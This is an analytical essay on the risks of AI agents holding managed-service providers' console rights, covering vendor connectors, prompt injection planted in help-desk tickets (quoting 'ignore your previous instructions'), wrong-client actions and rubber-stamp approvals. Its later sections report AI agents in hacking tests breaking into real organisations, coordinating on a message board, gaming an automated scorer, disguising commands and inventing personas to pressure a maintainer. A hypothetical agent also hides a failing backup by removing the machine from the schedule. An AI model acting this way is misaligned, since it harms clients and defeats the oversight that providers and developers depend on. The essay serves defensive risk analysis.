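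In its November announcement, Kaseya promises both data and "actions" but does not list the functions that make changes. The best guide to what a Datto RMM connector could do is the platform's programming interface, which other programs use to give it instructions. According to Datto, a program can use this interface to read patches and alerts, mark alerts as resolved, move a device between sites and start a quick job, which runs a script with SYSTEM rights.

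The manual's table of requests has no entry for writing a new script, so a program would have to choose one from the provider's library. That limit is useful, but a request can also pass values to the script. If the library contains a general-purpose script that runs any command it receives, the limit does little to restrict what the program can do.

Outside programmers have also built connectors for Kaseya's products. *Datto RMM MCP Server*, by am3cramirez, offers 46 functions with "full read/write access". Glama, a directory of such connectors, lists another for VSA that can run stored procedures on a client's machine after asking the user to confirm. A provider that installs one of these trusts a stranger's code with a key to its console, much as providers did with the RMM+ extension in ScreenConnect.

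N-able launched its MCP server in April 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *N-able launches MCP server and N-zo AI for UEM ops*). It has since documented several connectors, including a general one in a company guide and one for each of its two RMM platforms, in *N-central MCP Server* (2026) and *N-sight AI Connect*.

| Connector | Read-only access | What else it can do |
|---|---|---|
| N-able MCP, for all connected products | At a separate web address | Run scripts and modify devices |
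| N-able's N-central server | 60 functions | Create customers, user roles and patch schedules, among 23 functions that create or modify |
| N-able's N-sight server | 23 functions, also available as a separate program | Approve patches, run scheduled tasks and release quarantined files, among 13 write actions |

The N-central server looks the safest of the three. The May 2026 guide lists no function for running a script or for deleting a customer or device. But it describes every read function as "safe to call any time", and one of those functions retrieves a client's registration token, which presumably lets a new machine join that client's group. In 2021 the VSA attackers may have registered fake machines to get the identifiers they needed, so an AI agent with read-only access could still expose a token useful to an attacker.

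A change can also do harm without involving a script. The same server can change when a list of machines may install patches. If a model chose a time when those machines were always off, they might go unpatched for weeks before anyone noticed.

N-able recommends starting with the read-only address of its general connector and treating full access "with the same care as direct access to your N-able platform". But its guide says the examples use the preview address "for safety", when the sample settings use a read-only address and the preview address also has full write access. A technician who followed that sentence instead of the samples could let a model run scripts on clients' machines while believing he had chosen the cautious option.

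ConnectWise builds AI agents into its platform. The company's *Building technology around the outcomes MSPs and IT Teams need* (2026) describes two demonstrations. In one, the AI wrote a new script to repair a user's email, and the technician connected to the machine and fixed the problem. In the other, the AI picked a script from the provider's catalogue, filled in the settings and asked the technician to confirm.

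A script from the catalogue is safer because someone has at least had the chance to test it. A new script may fit the fault better, but the technician has to read code that nobody has run, perhaps while the client waits on the phone. In September ConnectWise was still planning its own MCP server and said it had worked on the security controls first.

Syncro, another maker of software for MSPs, lets its connector read data freely but requires a technician to approve anything that creates or changes a record, according to Channel Insider's *Syncro Launches MCP Server for Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot*.

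### The technician's identity and reach

An AI agent on these platforms usually uses a particular person's credentials. N-able ties each access token to the user who created it, and the token has that user's permissions. In its guide's example, a user has access to three of a provider's ten customers, so a model using that user's token can view only those three customers' devices.

Datto's keys also belong to individual users, and each key has its own security level, which determines what it can do. Unlike the shared RMM+ key, a Datto key stops working when the provider closes its user's account. According to an older Datto manual, restrictions on users once did not apply to the API, and an administrator's key gave access to the whole account.

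These controls can limit an AI agent to one client, but only if the provider sets up an account with that limit. If a technician looks after ten clients, an agent using the technician's token can reach all ten while working on a ticket from one. In a small firm, the owner may well set up the connector with their own account, which covers every client. A separate account for each client would be safer, but a provider with 50 clients would have 50 tokens to create, store and replace.

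AI agents that use employees' credentials also make it harder to tell from logs who or what made a change. Cloudflare's *WriteGuard* describes an agent that uses the credentials of an employee called Joe, so the programs it works in receive nothing that identifies the AI. Cloudflare's remedy is to label each change as the work of an AI session acting for a particular person. Without such a label, a provider investigating a damaging script might find a technician's name in the log and not know whether the technician ordered the script, an AI agent selected it, or someone ran it with stolen credentials.

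N-able gives conflicting advice on where to store the key. Its general guide tells technicians to put the token in the settings file of their AI program. Its N-sight instructions warn that the raw key "should never appear in your AI client config" and recommend a password store on shared or managed machines. The N-sight advice is better, because a token in a plain file on a technician's computer could let an intruder into the platform without a password or second login factor. The ScreenConnect attackers of autumn 2026 were trying to take over technicians' computers.

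### How much providers use these tools

Laura Dubois, who leads product management at N-able, told CRN in August 2026, "We're in the very early stages of leveraging AI for autonomous operations" (*N-able Looks To AI Agents To Help MSPs Automate More*). She said many MSPs were using AI to educate customers, write policies and carry out one-off projects. In a company announcement, ConnectWise's chief executive, Manny Rivelo, also placed the industry "in the early stages", and fully autonomous operations were described as a long-term goal (ConnectWise, 2026). Both companies sell AI and have an incentive to exaggerate its progress, so these admissions are more credible than their advertising.

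Kaseya's survey of MSPs found that 53% use AI to automate work in ticketing, patching and monitoring, but more than half have automated only about a quarter of their workflows. Kaseya's summary does not make clear whether the second figure covers all the providers surveyed or only those using AI. The automated workflows may also include ordinary scripts that don't use a language model. Only 13% earn meaningful revenue from AI and automation services, and Kaseya's chief executive, Rania Succar, told Fairfield that providers were struggling to turn AI into higher margins.

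Providers that describe their own use of AI mostly have it read, sort and summarise. Inspired IT, an Australian MSP, uses Kaseya's connectors to build meeting packs and client health reports every Monday. Its managing director, Matt Seeds, set the rule that "AI finds and suggests and people make the calls". The chief executive of Oversee My IT, a Texas provider, told CRN that the company has built AI agents to assign work, sort tickets and review email.

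Atera says its AI can resolve up to 40% of the simplest tickets on its own, and SuperOps makes a similar claim for routine IT work, according to CRN's *8 New AI Tools Aimed At Transforming An MSP's Operations*. "Up to 40%" is only an upper limit, so the claim would still hold for a provider where the figure was 5%. ConnectWise advertises a 45% reduction in ticket-handling time, but that number comes from modelling a typical provider with $3 million in annual revenue.

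Figures from real customers also need caution. Fusion Computing, a Toronto provider, reported 86% fewer escalations (tickets that junior staff pass to senior engineers) after it adopted ConnectWise's AI agents, according to ConnectWise (2026). Fusion was an early customer that ConnectWise had worked with closely, and ConnectWise gives no comparison with similar providers without the software. Escalations may have fallen because junior technicians solved more problems with the AI's help, or because they kept difficult tickets that they should have passed on.

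### One ticket through an AI agent

Suppose the receptionist at a dental practice emails her provider to say that the X-ray program won't open. The ticket is invented, but each step uses a function that vendors offered or demonstrated in 2026:

1. The AI turns her email into a ticket. ConnectWise offers this for emails, Teams messages and phone calls.
2. It classifies the ticket and assigns it to a technician.
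3. It reads earlier tickets, data from her computer and the provider's notes on the practice.
4. It decides that a Windows service has stopped and picks a script that restarts it.
5. The technician sees the proposal and clicks to confirm.
6. The platform sends the job to the management agent on her computer, which runs the script.
7. The AI records the repair and may set up a monitor for the same fault elsewhere.

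If all goes well, the receptionist can use the program again within minutes, and the technician doesn't have to search through several systems. The weaknesses below are inferences from how these products work, not reports of incidents at providers.

### Instructions hidden in a ticket

A language model receives the provider's instructions, the receptionist's email and the notes on the practice as text. It has no fully reliable way to distinguish the provider's instructions from instructions that somebody has planted in the email. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. An attacker might add a line to a ticket telling the model to treat the request as urgent, look up the server's administrator password and include it in the reply.

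Impostors have always emailed providers, and they can fool technicians as well as AI agents. But a technician who reads "ignore your previous instructions" in a message about an X-ray program will probably become suspicious. A model may also refuse the instruction, since AI companies train their models to resist such orders, but it may still obey if the attacker rewords the message.

The email in step 1 is the most obvious way in for an attacker, because anyone who can write to the help desk can supply the text, even without access to the provider's network. In step 3, the model also reads material from the client's computers, so an intruder who already controls one machine could put instructions in a file name or an error message and wait for the AI to investigate. The ScreenConnect attackers set a similar trap for technicians who connected to infected machines.

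The harm a planted instruction can do depends on which functions the AI agent can use. An agent that only sorts tickets could send an urgent one to the wrong queue, while one with access to documentation could reveal secrets. Glama's *itglue-mcp* describes a third-party connector for IT Glue whose password searches leave out the passwords, although a separate function retrieves them. A model would therefore need two calls to get a password, which protects against accidental disclosure but would do little against a planted instruction to make both.

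Read-only access reduces the danger without removing it. A model that can read a password in one program and send a reply through another can leak the password without changing anything in the first program. The provider has to consider the connectors together, even if it installed them months apart for different purposes.

The vendors' documents show that clients' text reaches models with access to other systems, but not how often an attack would succeed. As with the false guests in ScreenConnect sessions, a low success rate might still be enough for an attacker who can easily send many messages. But thousands of strange tickets would be easier to notice, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden could make far fewer attempts.

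### The right repair at the wrong client

The model can also cause harm without an attacker by acting on the wrong client's computer. Suppose the dental practice and a law office both have a computer called RECEPTION-01, and the model searches for that name with a token that covers both clients. It could choose the correct script but send it to the law office's computer. Restarting a service there might cause a minute's confusion, while reinstalling a program or restoring an old backup could destroy a day's work.

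Datto's programming interface identifies each device by a unique code, so the platform will not confuse two machines with the same name. The model can still pick the wrong code when it looks up the machine, and the platform will then carry out the order on the wrong machine. A permission check would not catch the mistake, since the technician whose token the model uses is allowed to work on both machines.

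People make this mistake too, but Datto's console warns a technician how many machines a quick job will reach. A program that creates jobs through the programming interface, one device at a time, skips that warning. By default, Datto limits a provider's whole account to 100 write requests a minute, so a program could still start a job on each of a provider's 1,000 machines in about ten minutes.

Some functions are designed to act across clients. In ConnectWise's demonstration, the AI could set up a monitor for the same problem on "ALL endpoints" so that the provider would catch it early elsewhere. Catching common faults this way is one of the best reasons to use a shared platform. But if the model misunderstood the fault, every client would get the same bad monitor. If the monitor only created tickets, it would waste technicians' time, but if it also started a repair script, it could apply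 the wrong fix to healthy machines.

An AI agent can disclose one client's information to another. When a dental practice reports a fault, the agent may search old tickets and find a remedy in one from a law office that had the same fault last month. The dental practice can use the remedy but should not see the names and details in that ticket. A technician would normally leave them out of the reply, but the agent may include them. Barring the agent from reading other clients' tickets would prevent this, but it would also remove many of the past remedies that make the agent's help valuable.

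As a precaution, N-able built its N-sight connector without a function for listing all devices at once, so a model has to list them site by site. The connector also blocks repeated calls to three functions within 30 seconds, to stop AI agents from looping on large accounts. Listing one site at a time narrows the search, but the model still has to pick the right site.

### When confirming becomes a habit

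The technician's confirmation in step 5 is meant to catch both a planted instruction and a wrong target, but it can do so only if he checks the proposal. Devolutions' remote-access software shows the user an AI-written command before running it. In Petri's *Why IT Pros Are Pairing “Agent Mode” AI With Remote Access*, a company representative describes the next step as "You just click confirm."

An AI agent that is usually right can make technicians check its proposals less carefully. Suppose a technician receives 40 proposals a day and one in 500 is wrong. He will see a wrong one about every two and a half working weeks, after approving some 499 good ones. By then he may be checking little more than the client's name. He would probably read every line if one proposal in five were wrong, but no provider would keep paying for an agent that made so many mistakes.

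Careful checking also takes time that the product is meant to save. RealBytes, a ConnectWise customer, says the AI pays for itself if it saves each technician about 16 minutes a day. If a technician spends 30 seconds checking each of 40 proposals a day, that takes 20 minutes, so the AI has to save 36 minutes elsewhere to break even, unless RealBytes's estimate already allows for checking. A manager who bought the software to handle more clients with the same staff has little reason to encourage slow approvals.

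ConnectWise claims that it cut staff at its own security operations centre by 40% while handling three times as many alerts, or five times as many per remaining employee. Software now does much of the routine work, so those employees don't necessarily review five times as many alerts. ConnectWise presents the change as an improvement in service and says it moved experienced staff to harder cases. But fewer people are there to notice if the software wrongly closes an alert.

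Approval can also happen once, in advance. According to N-able's general guide, the AI program's settings must explicitly permit a function called "execute", the only function that needs such permission. The guide does not describe a separate request for approval before each script. A technician who enables the function to solve one problem may leave it on, and the model could later use it for a ticket that he has not read.

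Even a conscientious technician may approve a harmful command if the confirmation window shows only the model's summary, such as "restart the X-ray service at the dental practice". A planted instruction that changed the choice of script could have changed the summary too. To catch it, the technician would need to see the actual command, the target machine and the client's name as recorded by the platform, and know the script well enough to recognise that it does something different from the action in the summary.

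## What the cases imply for AI agents with a provider's rights

If a technician unknowingly approves a harmful command, the damage depends on how many machines the AI agent can reach and how soon somebody withdraws its access. Five attacks and one accident illustrate both factors.

| Case | Route to control | Right used | Clients reached | Speed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hopper, from 2014 or earlier | Technicians' stolen passwords | Administrator accounts on clients' systems | About two dozen on record, perhaps many more | Years | No clear end; the group changed its tools after exposure in 2017 |
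| Kaseya VSA, July 2021 | Login flaw in providers' own servers | Jobs for the management agent | About 1,500 | Two hours from first commands to encryption | Encryption began before the first warning; a patch followed nine days later |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | No intruder; a faulty file passed the checks | Automatic updates to security software | 8.5 million machines | 78 minutes | CrowdStrike withdrew the file; many machines needed repair by hand |
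| N-central, August 2026 | Flaw that made outsiders administrators | Remote-control sessions | No total; nine through one provider | One victim lost its network within a day | Hotfixes, and a search for tools the attackers had left |
| ConnectWise credentials, October 2026 | Stolen application credentials | Application permissions in Microsoft 365 | More than 300 in Huntress' count | Under two and a half hours | ConnectWise shut off access after almost two days |
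| ScreenConnect add-on, November 2026 | Shared key, blank by default | Commands to groups of machines | 48 organisations in the first wave | About 90 minutes | ConnectWise disabled the add-on where it could |

In all six cases, the harmful commands or files reached clients through a channel that their systems accept by design, so nobody had to break into the dental practice and the law office separately. A client could do little more than unplug its computers or disable an application in its own tenant. Only the provider or the software maker could close the channel for the other clients.

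The cases differ most in how hard it was to gain control. REvil's affiliate used flaws that almost nobody knew about, whereas a blank key may have been enough in the November case. In the CrowdStrike outage, nobody had to gain control, because the company's own staff sent out the file.

Closing the route did not always end the harm. Machines that crashed in 2024 stayed down after CrowdStrike withdrew its file, and the intruders at HP came back after each clean-up. The November attacks continued for days on some providers' own servers, according to Splashtop's *SCKit ScreenConnect attacks*.

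### From a provider's rights to harm by an AI agent

An AI agent that a provider has connected to its console starts with the kind of access those attackers had to steal. That suggests an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A hub's rights replace most of the hacking that an attacker would otherwise have to do.
2. Providers are giving AI agents those rights.
3. Some AI agents act beyond their orders.
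4. An AI agent could therefore harm many client networks without being good at hacking.

To judge how dangerous a model is, AI companies and governments test how well it hacks. If the argument holds, a model that does badly in those tests could still do wide damage from a provider's console, though the argument doesn't show how likely that is.

### How much hacking the rights replace

The October attack comes close to a controlled comparison because the group's skill and AI tools stayed the same while its access changed. It failed when it guessed passwords and succeeded when it had ConnectWise's credentials.

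A provider's rights mainly save an attacker the work of breaking into each client network. The N-central attackers still had to find each network's domain controllers and shut down security software. APT10's operators had to search for particular documents, and sometimes did so clumsily. Some antivirus products caught the Kaseya ransomware even though it arrived with administrator rights. An attacker who wants one company's designs, or who wants to encrypt files on well-defended machines, therefore needs more than access to the management console.

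Crude disruption takes much less planning after entry than theft or extortion. A counting error at CrowdStrike stopped 8.5 million computers, and the functions technicians use daily in a provider's console can uninstall a program, change a firewall setting or delete a folder on every client's machines. The premise is therefore strong for disruption but weaker for theft or extortion.

### Which rights AI agents have so far

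Some products already give AI agents a provider's rights. N-able's general connector, for example, can run scripts on clients' machines. Few providers use AI this way day to day, since most of those that talk about their use of AI still have it read, sort and suggest.

Security companies are also adopting AI agents. Huntress advertises one that "investigates every alert" alongside its analysts. Investigating an alert is a smaller power than isolating a machine, but the agent's findings may still shape what the analysts do. An agent that wrongly dismissed an alert could leave an intruder in place.

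The argument applies fully only where an AI agent can act alone or where technicians approve its actions out of habit. As of late 2026, providers are only starting to give AI agents some of those rights. Pressure to handle more machines per technician may lead providers to stop requiring approval over time.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The premise with the most detailed evidence is that some AI agents act beyond their orders. In July and August 2026, three investigations described AI agents that had attacked real organisations during tests of the agents' hacking ability.

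| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests | UK AI Security Institute's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Exploit one specified flaw in a program | Find hidden data on a fictional network | Solve a challenge on a simulated network |
| Scale | Tens of thousands of agents | 141,006 runs under review | 122 runs, seven models |
| Acted against real organisations or people | About 700 agents | 6 runs | 10 runs |
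| Internet access | Agents broke out of isolation | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |

In the largest case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Because the transcripts were so long, they left much of the reading to other AI agents, which made errors. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, so the figures are good estimates at best.

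In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to use one particular flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some of those with impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages for one another in a store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board.

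Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. Agents also used a malicious dataset to make Hugging Face's server return unrelated data, and hundreds of them joined in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists learning how the scorer worked as their most common reason.

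The share of agents that misbehaved depends heavily on which agents one counts. The 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of all the agents, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help their "peers".

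An OpenAI researcher suggested that training to collaborate might explain some of the agents' behavior, since they may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against hacking switched off.

### Anthropic's review and the British tests

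After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered three organisations' systems in six of 141,006 runs. The models used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment.

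The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. It recognised each time that the system was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
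- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That reading is reasonable for the early steps, since the prompts asked for an attack and set no limits on where to look. It fits Opus 4.7's behaviour less well, because that model continued the attack after its mistaken belief had ended. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against drawing a trend from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

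The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and two came from GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of its 35 runs. There were none in the 44 runs with the other five models.

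In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had neither told the agents to deceive anyone nor forbidden it, and a faulty prompt made some of them believe that no permitted solution existed. Some agents went beyond the task even when they had the instructions to solve it properly.

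The rates of unauthorised runs, one in 12 at AISI and one in about 23,500 at Anthropic, are too far apart to average. The tests differed in tasks, prompts and access, and Anthropic counted only the six runs that ended in a real break-in, whereas AISI also counted failed attempts. The investigations also overlap, because Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each appear in two of them. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern, though they did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

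The premise is only that some AI agents exceed their orders, and the Hugging Face attack is enough to support it. None of these tests measured how often this happens in ordinary work.

### A hacking test and a provider's console

A provider asks its AI agent to repair computers, whereas the test agents had orders to break into them. An agent working on a printer ticket has no obvious reason to look for flaws in a server. The provider would also normally use a public model with its filters on, and Anthropic says those filters would have blocked what its models did in the tests. A provider might run only a few dozen agents, which makes a crowd like the one on the ExploitGym message board less likely.

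Other differences make the console more dangerous. The test agents had to find a way into real systems, while an agent with a provider's rights already has access. Filters against hacking may also help less, because they detect actions such as attempts to exploit a flaw. The same command to remove a program from 300 machines can be ordinary maintenance or, if no technician wanted it, sabotage.

An AI agent at a provider may also face tasks it cannot complete. Suppose a nightly backup keeps failing because a disk is worn out, and the agent's job is to clear the alert. The agent cannot repair the disk with a script, but it could clear the alert by removing the computer from the backup schedule. The dental practice would discover the missing backups when it next needed one. This would resemble the ExploitGym agents' efforts to get a passing score on tasks they could not solve, and it would require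 no hacking.

An agent could also be wrong about what it is working on. Anthropic's models mistook real companies for part of an exercise. Providers often keep test machines for trying out updates, and an agent that mistook a client's server for one of these might treat it with far less care.

Agents may also obtain rights that nobody gave them. Exposed credentials helped OpenAI's agents get into Hugging Face, and a provider's notes on its clients can contain many passwords. If a provider limits an AI agent to one client in the console but lets it search all the notes, the agent may find passwords that let it reach other clients.

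Even then, harm at one client does not necessarily spread to others. The agents in the tests overstepped while pursuing the task they had, and at a provider that task usually concerns one client. For the harm to spread, the task has to cover many clients, as a fleet-wide update or a new monitoring rule does, or the agent has to see some advantage in reaching further. The argument's conclusion is most plausible for fleet-wide jobs, which are also where automation saves the most work.

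The conclusion does not depend entirely on disobedience. Even an agent trained never to exceed its orders could misread a fault and apply the wrong repair everywhere, or follow an instruction that an outsider had hidden in a ticket.

None of the cases in the table at the start of this section involved a provider's own AI agent using its rights against clients. The October attack comes closest, because AI agents used a hub's credentials in it, but they were working for the attackers. AISI said in August that there was "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios". This is only modestly reassuring, because few providers let AI agents act alone, so there have been few opportunities for such an incident, and one could go unnoticed if the log recorded the agent's work under a technician's name.

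### How many machines before someone revokes access

The November attack provides real figures for how fast a console can spread harm. A simple sum gives the exposure, up to the total number of machines within reach:

machines affected = machines reached per minute × minutes until someone revokes access

Otto (2026) reports in *Rogue remote-access campaign spread through ScreenConnect add-on, researchers say* that the intruder reached roughly a third of the 288 machines in the first 10 minutes and all of them within about 90. That is about 9.6 machines a minute for the first 10 minutes and about 2.4 a minute after that.

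The table compares access that ends after five minutes with access that ends after an hour, which is the response time Sophos promises some clients in most serious cases. The last row applies Datto's default limit of 100 write requests a minute to the earlier example of a provider with 1,000 machines, assuming one request per machine.

| Rate | Revoked after 5 minutes | Revoked after 60 minutes |
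|---|---|---|
| As in November, fast and then slower | 48 machines | 216 machines |
| November's fastest rate throughout, with more machines in reach | 48 machines | 576 machines |
| Datto's default limit, 1,000 machines in reach | 500 machines | all 1,000 machines |

The November rate was far below what a platform allows, even though it combined the activity of several consoles. Capstone Technologies Group's *ScreenConnect Attacks Breach MSPs and Impact Dozens of Organizations* relays a slightly earlier count of 286 machines and reports at least six compromised providers, which works out to an average of fewer than 50 counted machines per provider.

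In the November row, revoking access after five minutes instead of an hour saves 168 machines, more than three-quarters of those that would otherwise be hit. At Datto's limit, it saves half the fleet. To keep the damage under 50 machines at that limit, someone would have to revoke access within 30 seconds, which no technician will do reliably.

The minutes in the sum are counted from the first harmful action, not the first alert. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the unauthorised activity had started on 25 July. Even November's slower rate would cover more than 10,000 machines in three days, ten times as many as the example provider has.

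The sum is also correct only if damage appears as soon as a command arrives. The Kaseya attackers sent their commands in advance and set the machines to wait, so an administrator counting encrypted computers at 12:29 would have found none. A badly chosen update window could also go unnoticed for weeks.

An ordinary script can send commands as fast as an AI agent can, so AI does not change the rates much, but it may change how long the access lasts. Defenders found the October intruders partly because the sign-ins came from an unfamiliar address. An AI agent that the provider installed would not give them that clue, because it signs in from the expected place, with the expected token, at any hour.

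### Many providers, but few AI models

The fragmentation of the market is the best reason to doubt that one misbehaving AI agent could disable a large share of a country's small businesses. Britain alone has nearly 13,000 providers. An agent with one provider's token can harm only that provider's clients, and the average provider hit through Kaseya had about 36 clients.

Fragmentation protects less well against problems at a supplier that many providers share, as the theft of ConnectWise's credentials showed. AI models could become another shared dependency. Kaseya has opened its platform to Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, and Syncro's connector works with both and with ChatGPT. Two unconnected providers on competing platforms may therefore rely on the same model.

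Providers whose agents run on the same model share the model's behavior but not each other's access. Each provider still has its own token, and a fault in the model does not let one provider's agent into another's console. But if an update made the model more likely to reinstall a program when a restart would do, agents at thousands of providers could start doing so in the same week. Microsoft Defender's mistaken removal of Datto's management agent in 2026 spread in this way, through a common product and without a shared password.

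The Hugging Face attack is some evidence that copies of a model misbehave together. Nearly all the attackers ran on one model, and nearly all the established users of the message board joined in. But they were also reading each other's messages and had similar tasks, so they had more in common than the model. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 stayed within the rules in 34 of 43 runs and broke them in nine, so the same model can behave differently from one run to the next, even on similar work.

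Small faults could be hard to spot for the same reason that fragmentation limits large ones. Take 5,000 providers whose AI agents each carry out 40 actions a day, and suppose that an update makes one action in 1,000 harmful (all invented figures):

- 5,000 providers × 40 actions ÷ 1,000 = 200 harmful actions a day
- 40 actions ÷ 1,000 = one harmful action per provider every 25 working days

Each provider would see an occasional mishap and probably blame the technician or the client's old computer. Only a company with data from many providers could recognise the pattern. The model's maker sees requests from many providers, but it may never learn that a server failed the next morning.

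The possibility that agents at different providers might work together is more speculative. OpenAI's agents found each other through shared infrastructure that nobody had intended for that use, and one of AISI's agents left public notes that later agents found and used. Those agents had the same or closely related tasks. Agents at separate providers would have less to gain from cooperating, and none of the three investigations examined that situation.

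### What small clients have to lose

Another objection is that the clients are mostly small firms. An AI system that got into a dental practice's network would find no power station to sabotage and no data centre where it could run copies of itself. An office computer is far too weak to run a leading model, and a thousand of them spread across offices with slow connections would be a poor substitute for a data centre.

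This argument is persuasive against the most extreme scenarios, but much less so against ordinary harm, because many small losses can add up and people depend on small organisations more than their size suggests. The attacks on the Texas towns and on Coop interrupted public services and food supplies. If every dental practice in a district used the same provider, an attack through that provider could leave patients with no other local practice to go to.

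Some providers also have large clients that interest spies, as Cloud Hopper showed. A typical provider's clients have little of strategic value, but a dangerous case could involve an atypical provider.

### Loud and quiet misuse

People usually notice when many computers fail at once. Kaseya received its first reports within about 90 minutes of the encryption, and Huntress detected the October sign-ins on the day they happened. If an AI agent damaged a thousand machines, clients would soon call. This limits how long obvious misuse can last and makes it likely that someone would eventually trace the cause.

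But a fast agent can finish before anyone calls to report a problem, as the exposure sum shows. Noticing the problem also does not protect against irreversible actions, such as deleting a file that had no backup.

Access that goes unnoticed is harder to limit. Cloud Hopper lasted for years partly because the spies' sessions looked like technicians' work. Organisations can also miss intrusions that don't involve a skilled spy. Anthropic's models entered three organisations, and neither of the two that Anthropic reached had detected anything, although the earliest incident dated back to April.

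In a current example, Network Security Magazine reports that Huntress has recorded 2,408 unauthorised ScreenConnect guest sessions since 3 November, on at least 118 servers that providers run themselves. Many of the sessions used the names of cryptocurrency exchanges. Huntress has seen nothing follow from them so far. They may be failed attempts or preparations, and a provider that finds one in its logs has little evidence to tell which.

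An AI agent with access to a provider's console could do harm that goes unnoticed, even if it wasn't trying to hide anything. For example, it might weaken a security setting to make a program work. The log would show a routine change by an authorised user, and no machine would crash, so nobody would have a reason to investigate.

There is less evidence of deliberate concealment. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had disguised as other commands, but the examples they saw were small, obvious tests meant to help find a way to fool the automated scorer. Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The AISI agent did set out to deceive people, and it edited its earlier posts when someone challenged it in public. But it also sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and that unusual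 traffic led to its detection, whereas an agent acting through a provider's console would not need Tor.

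## Laws, contracts and technical limits on providers' access

Some limits reduce harm even if nobody notices the misuse. If a stolen password opens only one client's network, the thief cannot use it to damage 50 of them. In May 2022, security agencies in Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint advice for providers and their clients. That advice, NCSC's *Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers* (2022), covers credentials, access rights, logs and backups, among other things. It has no legal force, so a provider can ignore it unless a client has written its recommendations into the contract.

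### Separate credentials for each client

The agencies tell providers not to reuse administrator credentials across customers, and tell customers to require this in their contracts. A thief who stole the password a technician uses for a dental practice would then need a different one to get into a law office.

Using a different password for each client helps only if the passwords are also stored separately. The intruders at HP repeatedly stole whole directories of credentials, so 50 different passwords in one file would have given its clients little protection. A password store that releases one credential at a time and records each request is safer, but it slows technicians down. A technician who handles 30 tickets a day and makes one 20-second request for each would lose ten minutes a day.

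Separate credentials would not have stopped the Kaseya or N-central attackers, who took over servers that already controlled every client's machines. In the October attack, only ConnectWise could have separated the credentials. If it had used a different application credential for every 100 tenants, a thief who stole one credential could have entered at most 100 tenants. But the thief might have found all the credentials in the same place.

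### Rights that expire

Microsoft's older system for providers, called delegated admin privileges, gave them broad rights in clients' tenants with no end date. Ingram Micro's *How To Enable the Granular Delegated Admin Privileges* explains that a provider's designated administrators could enter every customer's tenant by default, and that the provider could not divide this access by employee or customer. Microsoft's *GDAP migration FAQ* says the company is retiring the system because such powerful, long-lived rights are open to attack, and cites the NOBELIUM break-ins as an example.

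The replacement is granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP). According to Microsoft's *Introduction to granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP)*, a provider can limit this access to particular roles and a fixed period, the client must explicitly approve it, and the request expires after 90 days if the client does nothing.

Narrow roles under Microsoft's granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP) could have limited what Murky Panda did with a Microsoft reseller's administrator account in 2025. But GDAP lets a provider request powerful roles, and a busy client may approve whatever the provider requests. GDAP governs the roles of the provider's staff, whereas the October attackers signed in as an application that clients had approved separately.

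Access rights can also be set to expire within hours. NCSC and its partners recommend using accounts with full privileges only when strictly necessary, and considering time-based privileges. If a technician needs full rights over a client's network for one hour a week, those rights can be off for the other 167. An intruder with the technician's password would then have to wait for that hour or find a way to switch the rights on. The drawback is that a technician may be unable to repair a server that fails at the weekend if the person who can grant the rights can't be reached.

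### Approval and caps for orders to many machines

Banks have long required a second person to approve large payments, but the Five Eyes advice does not include a similar check for large jobs. A platform could hold any job that affects more than one client until another technician approves it from a separate account. This would protect against a single stolen login, and against an AI agent that picks the wrong fix for every client. It would not work at a one-person provider, and two tired technicians can still approve a bad script.

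Where the platform enforces the rule also matters. The Kaseya attackers controlled the server, so they could probably have bypassed a check that ran on it. In a stronger design, the management agent on each client machine would accept a job only if it carried two digital signatures, made with keys that technicians keep on their own devices. A hijacked server could then pass on signed jobs but not create them. The software makers would have to build this and apply it to extensions and remote-control sessions too, since the attackers of August and November 2026 could otherwise have bypassed it.

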